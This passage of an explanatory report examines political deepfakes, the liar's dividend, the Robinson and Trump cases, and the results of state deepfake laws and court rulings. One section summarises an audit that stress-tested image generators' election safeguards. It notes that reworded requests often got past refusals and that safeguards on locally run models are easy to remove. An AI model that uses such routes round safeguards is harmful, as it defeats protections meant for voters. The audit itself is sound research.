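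Some voters may dismiss real footage as fake without a politician prompting them. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* that people often mistook a real video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

### Whether trust is falling

The op-ed says politicians gain from the liar's dividend at the expense of accountability and of trust in institutions such as government and the media. The experiments support the claim about accountability but not the one about trust. A politician who lied about a written report did better than one who apologized. But in all four experiments that used silence as the comparison, people who read a false claim of misinformation trusted the media about as much as people who did not. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference either.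 None of these studies measured trust in government.

One apparent exception comes from October 2021, when trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. But it was also 0.09 lower after a plain denial than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust, because a politician who apologizes confirms that the press was right. If so, the false claim did not damage trust, but the press missed the gain that an apology would have brought.

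Schiff and his co-authors reported no fall in trust and called this an "optimistic note", but it does not prove that trust is safe. Each participant read one or two statements from politicians who had left office. A party leader who calls the news fake every week for years might have an effect that so few statements do not. Testing that hypothesis would mean following the same people over a long period.

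Low trust in the media may be more a cause of the liar's dividend than a result of it. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no false claim said they trusted the media, and people who already distrust reporters have less reason to reject a politician's denial. Grohmann and colleagues found that participants who thought the genuine video was manipulated tended to trust the media less. The correlation was weak (−0.20) and cannot show which attitude came first.

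### Mark Robinson's denial

On September 19, 2024, CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written racist and sexually explicit posts on a pornography forum between 2008 and 2012. CNN had matched the account to Robinson through biographical details and a shared email address, according to the Washington Examiner. Robinson denied writing the posts. His reply to CNN, which appears in ABC11's *Mark Robinson called himself 'black NAZI!' in posts on porn message board*, used both approaches that the experiments had tested. He remarked on the incredible things people can do with the internet now and called the report a distraction from the issues facing the state.

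Robinson later said that an adversary had spent a million dollars to discredit him with the help of AI, the Rhino Times reported. An expert told WCNC, a Charlotte television station, that only the site's creator could have fabricated posts with those dates. When Robinson sued CNN in October, he gave an explanation that did not require AI, arguing that anyone could have used his data from a breach to create accounts, according to Fortune (2024).

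His support fell quickly. A poll by East Carolina University, reported by WFAE (2024), put his support among Republicans at 63%, down from 83% earlier in September. Meredith College was already interviewing voters when the story broke. In its poll, Robinson dropped from 42% before the story to 37% after it, while his Democratic opponent, Josh Stein, stayed at 50%, according to Raw Story's *Mark Robinson's support declines further following CNN report*. As in the experiments, the voters who changed their minds seem to have moved mostly into the middle, although here they moved away from the politician.

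The best evidence on whether voters believed Robinson's denial is Elon University Poll's *North Carolina Public Opinion Poll* (2024), taken in mid-October. Of the voters who had heard about the posts, 23% believed the denial, 48% did not and 29% were unsure. Republicans were far more likely to believe it (40%) than independents (11%) or Democrats (8%). The poll did not ask about AI, so it cannot show how many people believed his claim about AI.

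Robinson's election loss does not show that his denial failed. The experiments give reason to expect that a false claim of fakery will reduce the damage from a scandal, not eliminate it. Judging the denial would require knowing how Robinson would have done if he had apologized or said nothing, which polls cannot measure. Many Republicans, including Trump, also distanced themselves from him, according to ABC News' *North Carolina governor candidate Mark Robinson sues CNN over report*. That may have lost him votes whatever he said. Still, most voters who knew about the posts either believed him or were unsure, despite strong evidence against him.

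The split by party is harder to reconcile with the experiments, in which false claims of fakery reduced opposition across the political spectrum. Both results can be right, since believing a denial is different from opposing a politician less. But the experiments used former politicians and fairly mild scandals, partly to avoid influencing real elections. Schiff and his co-authors recognized that voters might be more divided, and harder to persuade, when the politician was still active. In North Carolina, most of the benefit of Robinson's denial probably came from his own party's voters.

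### Trump and the Harris crowd

The other well-known case concerned a photograph of Harris's rally at a Detroit airport on August 7, 2024. Trump posted that "there was nobody at the plane" and that Harris had used AI to create the crowd. Joffe-Block (2024), in *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated matter*, explains that this was easy to disprove. An NPR reporter was there, along with thousands of supporters, many of whom took pictures from other angles. Farid ran the photograph through two detection models and found no sign of AI. The distorted hands that people online had pointed to came from a low-resolution copy.

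When a reporter challenged him on the false claim, Trump neither repeated nor withdrew it. He cast general doubt instead, replying, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there," and then boasted about his own crowds.

The Atlantic Council (2024) observed that Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity instead of avoiding responsibility for something he had done, so this was not the kind of liar's dividend that the experiments tested. A closer example is his false claim in December 2023, described by Tuquero, that AI had produced a montage of his gaffes. The clips were real, and because they were video, the experiments suggest that the claim would have gained him little unless he also used it to attack his opponents.

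Nobody seems to have polled voters on whether they believed the crowd was fake. A YouGov survey on August 14, reported by the Miami Herald, found that 38% of Americans thought Trump usually drew bigger crowds and 32% thought Harris did. That opinion could easily predate the claim, since Trump had been holding large rallies for years. Mert Bayar of the University of Washington told Joffe-Block that the claim probably appealed to people who already believed Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, by confirming their distrust of the party.

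Some of Trump's supporters continued to spread the claim that the crowd did not exist after reporters had disproved it. One image they shared as proof showed AI-generated faces, with a caption accusing the Harris campaign of circulating them. The campaign had not circulated the image, which CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* traced to someone who ran a parody account.

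## What platforms and state laws achieved

Reporters disproved Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd, but some of his supporters kept repeating it. In their May 2024 op-ed, Schiff and colleagues had proposed fact-checking as one of four remedies for false claims of fakery. They wanted fact-checkers to examine a politician's denial as well as the original story, and their own experiment gave the idea some support. But they acknowledged that some people will not look for fact-checks or do not trust the organizations that publish them, even though those organizations tend to agree with each other.

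They also proposed watermarks, which can be a visible logo or information hidden in the file. OpenAI had committed to an industry standard for recording the origin of images from its DALL-E 3 generator. Meta was labeling images from its own generator and had promised to label other AI images that people uploaded. According to the op-ed, watermarks work only if people notice and understand them and trust the company behind them. They also have to be tamper-proof, which nobody had achieved. Watermarks would also do little about the false denials that worked best in the team's experiments, because those were denials of written reports.

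Schiff has studied labels himself. His 2024 Caltech seminar and a 2025 conference talk were both titled "Watering Down Watermarks: The Effectiveness of Labeling Deepfakes". The title suggests doubts, but his website gives no results, so the study can't be used here as evidence for or against labels. The site also lists a recording of the 2024 panel of the Academic Alliance for AI Policy, a coalition of researchers that he chairs, but doesn't summarize his remarks.

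The other two remedies work more slowly. The first was to teach people, in schools and through public campaigns, how to judge news sources and how AI and social media work. A school program proposed in May could not have reached many voters by November. The second was to track incidents, as the Purdue database does, so that journalists and legislators know what is happening. Tracking does not prevent incidents by itself, but it can show which kinds of deepfake deserve a response.

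Bans are not among the four. The op-ed mentions legislation only as something the database could inform.

### Did the precautions reduce the harm?

After the election, Schiff told Tuquero that deepfake detection and efforts to raise public awareness, "as well as straight-up bans, I think all mattered". It is not clear which bans he meant, but he could have been thinking of state laws, the federal ban on AI voices in robocalls, or OpenAI's rule against using its services for political campaigns. He also thought that attention from advocates, officials, researchers and the public had made a difference, though he said that platforms still had much to do as the technology improved.

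Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in advertisements about politics or social issues, TikTok began labeling some AI content automatically, and OpenAI stopped its users from generating images of real people. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates and Biden. These refusals are the most direct evidence for Schiff's claim, because each one stopped a particular tool from making a particular image. But the requests were not necessarily attempts to deceive. If people wanted the same mix of images that the Purdue team found online, most of the refused pictures would have been jokes or praise. The totals also do not show how many people gave up and how many tried another tool.

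The safeguards also had gaps. PolitiFact found that Meta's generator readily produced images that could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. In a test published in August 2023, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, but this is weak evidence of how OpenAI's safeguards worked a year later.

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) provides a better test. The three Princeton researchers used a language model to turn 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 requests for photographs. From early August to the end of November 2024, they sent the same requests every week to image generators from OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller company, StarryAI.

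| Company | Requests refused | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | Removed politicians' names from nearly all the requests it accepted |
| Stability AI | 15% | Refused almost nothing until two weeks before the vote |
| StarryAI | 0% | No changes to requests |

OpenAI's protection was stronger than its refusal rate suggests, because the system also rewrote requests to remove politicians' names. When the researchers asked for a picture of Tim Walz campaigning around the country, the system changed the request to a "Caucasian male politician" before making the picture. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still named a politician, so the tool was nearly useless for producing a deepfake of a particular candidate, at least with requests like these.

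Before late October, anyone could have used Stability AI to make a picture of Harris or Trump. Its refusal rate then jumped to about 64%, and reached 96% for images of people on the two presidential tickets. The company had announced no clear change of policy, and the stricter treatment ended two weeks after the election. StarryAI never refused a request.

Greene and colleagues also found that refusals were inconsistent. When OpenAI refused one version of a request, it refused a reworded version only a quarter of the time. OpenAI and Stability AI rarely refused the same request in the same week. A safeguard at one company does little if a user can get the picture from a competitor. Someone with more technical skill could also run a free model at home, where safeguards are absent or easy to remove.

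Many of the headlines described ordinary events such as rallies, so the low refusal rates do not prove that the companies missed dangerous requests. The audit shows that one company had a strong safeguard, another had one for about a month, and a third had none. Because the researchers measured what the tools would make and not what people posted, the audit cannot show how many deepfakes the safeguards kept out of the campaign.

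Schiff's claim needs evidence that the precautions reduced harm. Harm was low after companies and states acted, but it might have been low anyway, because misleading people without AI was easy, AI pictures still had visible flaws, and campaigns feared a backlash. Meta's figure that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated has the same problem. The share could be low because the precautions worked, or because AI was never going to be a large part of the problem.

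Comparisons would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether fewer candidate images made with Stability AI's tool appeared online after the company's sudden change in late October. They could also compare races for state office in states with and without election deepfake laws, although states that passed such laws may differ in other ways. This comparison would be much harder for the presidential race, because a post made in a state with no law can reach voters in every other state.

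The ban on AI voices in robocalls is the most promising single case for Schiff. Regulators acted within weeks of the fake Biden call, the consultant behind it faced heavy penalties, and nobody repeated the tactic on that scale. This response plausibly deterred some people, but the call's lack of visible success may also have discouraged imitators.

### How election deepfake laws work

Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the 2024 vote, according to Tuquero, and many of these required a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to an election. A disclaimer rule lets a campaign publish a deepfake if it tells viewers it is fake, while a ban forbids publication, usually of realistic fakes intended to deceive voters.

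*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes disclaimer rules as the most common type of state restriction. New Mexico and Mississippi require disclaimers, while Maryland and Texas have broader prohibitions. Other states, such as Virginia, let people sue over the use of their face or voice. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

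Requiring a disclaimer restricts speech less than a ban does, but the damaging picture stays in circulation and some viewers will miss the disclaimer. A ban removes the picture, but an official or judge has to decide what counts as deceptive, possibly within days of a vote. Both work best against campaigns and political committees, which can be identified and have money to lose, and are much weaker against anonymous accounts.

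### The Indiana law and Mike Braun's advertisement

The Purdue researchers were wrong about the law in their own state. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff told WISH-TV that an Indiana bill on election deepfakes "didn't get over the finish line" and would not be in effect in November. The Brookings op-ed Daniel Schiff co-wrote described Indiana's legislation as pending on May 30. But House Bill 1133 had become Public Law 81-2024 and had taken effect on March 12, according to the Indiana Election Division's *2024 Indiana Election Legislation Summary*. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Use of digitally altered media in elections* (2024) also records it as enacted.

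The op-ed also misstated what the law does, describing a proposal to prohibit "fabricated media" close to an election. The researchers may have been relying on an earlier version of the bill. The law instead requires a campaign communication that contains fabricated media depicting a candidate to state, "Elements of this media have been digitally altered or artificially generated." In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. A candidate depicted without the disclaimer can sue for damages, legal costs and a court order against the communication, but must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil lawsuits require.

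The law had its first prominent test that autumn. Mike Braun, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an advertisement with an altered photograph of his Democratic opponent, Jennifer McCormick, at a rally. His campaign had changed her supporters' ordinary McCormick campaign signs to read "No Gas Stoves!", according to WFYI's *Braun hits McCormick with negative, digitally altered ad in governor's race* (2024). The first version went to television stations without a disclaimer. Braun's campaign called this a mistake, sent out a labeled version and said he was the first candidate to comply with the new law.

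The law arguably covered the picture, though this is less obvious than the campaign's response suggests. Fabricated media includes a recording altered so that it gives a materially inaccurate picture of "an individual's speech, appearance, or conduct", in a way that a reasonable person would not recognize. The altered signs changed what McCormick's supporters seemed to be doing, though not her own face, words or actions, and the definition refers to "an individual", not "a candidate". The picture also showed McCormick, as the disclaimer rule requires. Braun's campaign accepted that it needed a disclaimer. McCormick does not appear to have sued, so no court settled the question.

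Two days after the first reports, Braun said he would use the original photograph instead, according to Indiana Public Media's *Republican Mike Braun to replace falsified image in attack ad* (2024). The episode is some of the best evidence that a state law affected a campaign in 2024. The law very probably explains the label, since the campaign cited it by number. It is less clear why Braun then dropped the picture, because a labeled version was legal and he was also facing bad publicity. The law did not stop the unlabeled version from airing, and Braun predicted that the advertisement's message would stick anyway.

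The case also shows an advantage of Indiana's wording: because the rule covers digital alteration of any kind, nobody had to establish whether the campaign had used AI. A law limited to AI would miss many cheapfakes, which were more common in 2024.

### The free speech objection

California went further than Indiana. On September 17, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive media about candidates and elections, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such material when users reported it. Christopher Kohls, who had made the fake Harris advertisement that Elon Musk shared in July, sued the same day. Newsom had publicly condemned the advertisement.

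Judge John Mendez blocked California's AB 2839 on October 2, 15 days after it took effect. AB 2655 was not due to take effect until January, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent Kohls. So neither law can have done much to protect the November vote, which weakens any claim that bans mattered in California, the most populous state.

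On August 29, 2025, Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the final ruling on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But because the law restricted speech based on its content, it also had to use the least restrictive means available, and he held that it did not.

Apart from his concerns about satire, Mendez considered AB 2839 viewpoint discrimination because it punished deceptive videos that could harm a candidate but not ones that could help a candidate. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, while other people faced stricter rules. Mendez also found the law much broader than the defamation and fraud rules to which the state compared it. It covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it didn't require proof that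 a voter had relied on the deception. Anyone who received the content could sue, not only the candidate.

California's best reply was that the law applied only to media a reasonable person would take for a real recording, and that it allowed parody with a label. Mendez rejected this too because he thought compulsory labels would "kill the joke", as Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported. According to Kohls's lawyers, the required label would not have fitted on his videos. They also report that the state could not say whether his Harris video broke the law, which contributed to the judge's finding that the law was too vague.

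Mendez preferred fact-checking and replies from other speakers. These remedies are reasonable for a video that circulates for months, as the Harris parody did, but less convincing for a fake released the night before a vote, when a correction may not reach people in time. A narrower ban could deal with that case. In Indiana Public Media's *New law on digital alteration of campaign media comes into play* (2024), Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, gave the example of a fake election official telling people to vote on Wednesday. He said that such a message has no redeeming value and that states should probably prohibit it.

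Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to The Washington Times (2025). California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026. The August 2025 judgments still appear to be the latest rulings.

In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on similar grounds, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Minnesota's ban survived an appeal the next month, but mainly because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order, so the decision does not establish that the ban is constitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

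### Whether Schiff changed his view of bans

In November 2025, Schiff, Wack and four co-authors made an argument close to the free speech objection. They warned that a "blanket approach" to deepfakes could treat satire like a malicious attack by a foreign actor, wasting resources and possibly infringing on legitimate political expression. They wanted the response to depend on the type of deepfake: detection and quick debunking for realistic attacks, and teaching people about propaganda for realistic praise. They said obviously fictional attacks raise questions about the limits of satire.

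This does not contradict what Schiff told PolitiFact. He could believe that bans helped reduce harm in 2024 and also that many restricted too much speech. The article does not mention his earlier remark or say that bans failed, but it makes the phrase "straight-up bans" look too simple. Supporting narrow bans on realistic deception would be the position most consistent with both statements.

Even narrow bans have a legal problem that the article does not address. California's law, as written, targeted something close to the team's "darkfakes". Mendez objected partly because it covered negative portrayals but not positive ones. A legislature could avoid this objection by covering realistic positive portrayals too, but the law would then restrict more speech.

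The team's data do not show whether bans worked either. Realistic attacks were rare in their 2024 sample, but that may be because laws and platform rules discouraged people from making more, or because most people preferred jokes and fan art.

### The laws in the 2026 midterms

States kept passing laws despite the court defeats. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with election deepfake laws in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026). By June, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* put the number at more than 30, but that count includes general laws on the use of a person's likeness. There was still no federal law on such advertisements.

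A Senate campaign in Georgia showed that a disclaimer may change little. In November 2025, Representative Mike Collins's campaign released a video in which his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, seemed to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown. Intelligibberish reported that the audio was entirely fabricated, that a small on-screen notice disclosed the use of AI, and that the campaign planned to make more such videos. Schiff's team worries most about realistic attacks like this one, which a disclaimer rule would generally permit.

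Montana provides the clearest example of candidates using a law against altered advertisements in 2026. The political committee Accountability in State Government sent mailers with photographs of Republican candidates altered to add pride flags and pronoun buttons. Three candidates complained to the state's election regulator that the mailers broke a 2025 law. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content. The regulator opened an investigation, and the committee sued in May.

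In August, the day before a court hearing, the regulator concluded the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute represents both the committee and Kohls. On September 16 a federal judge still blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, finding that the law was probably unconstitutional because it discriminated by content and viewpoint. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the order protected only those two plaintiffs, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else before the November vote.

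The ruling suggests that disclaimer rules are also vulnerable to the free speech objection, especially when they apply only to negative advertisements. The mailers are also hard to place in the classification by Wack and colleagues. The regulator considered them satire, but a photograph of a politician with a pride flag is less obviously fictional than a picture of one as Darth Vader. Some voters in a Republican primary could have believed it, and the candidates who complained evidently thought it could hurt them.
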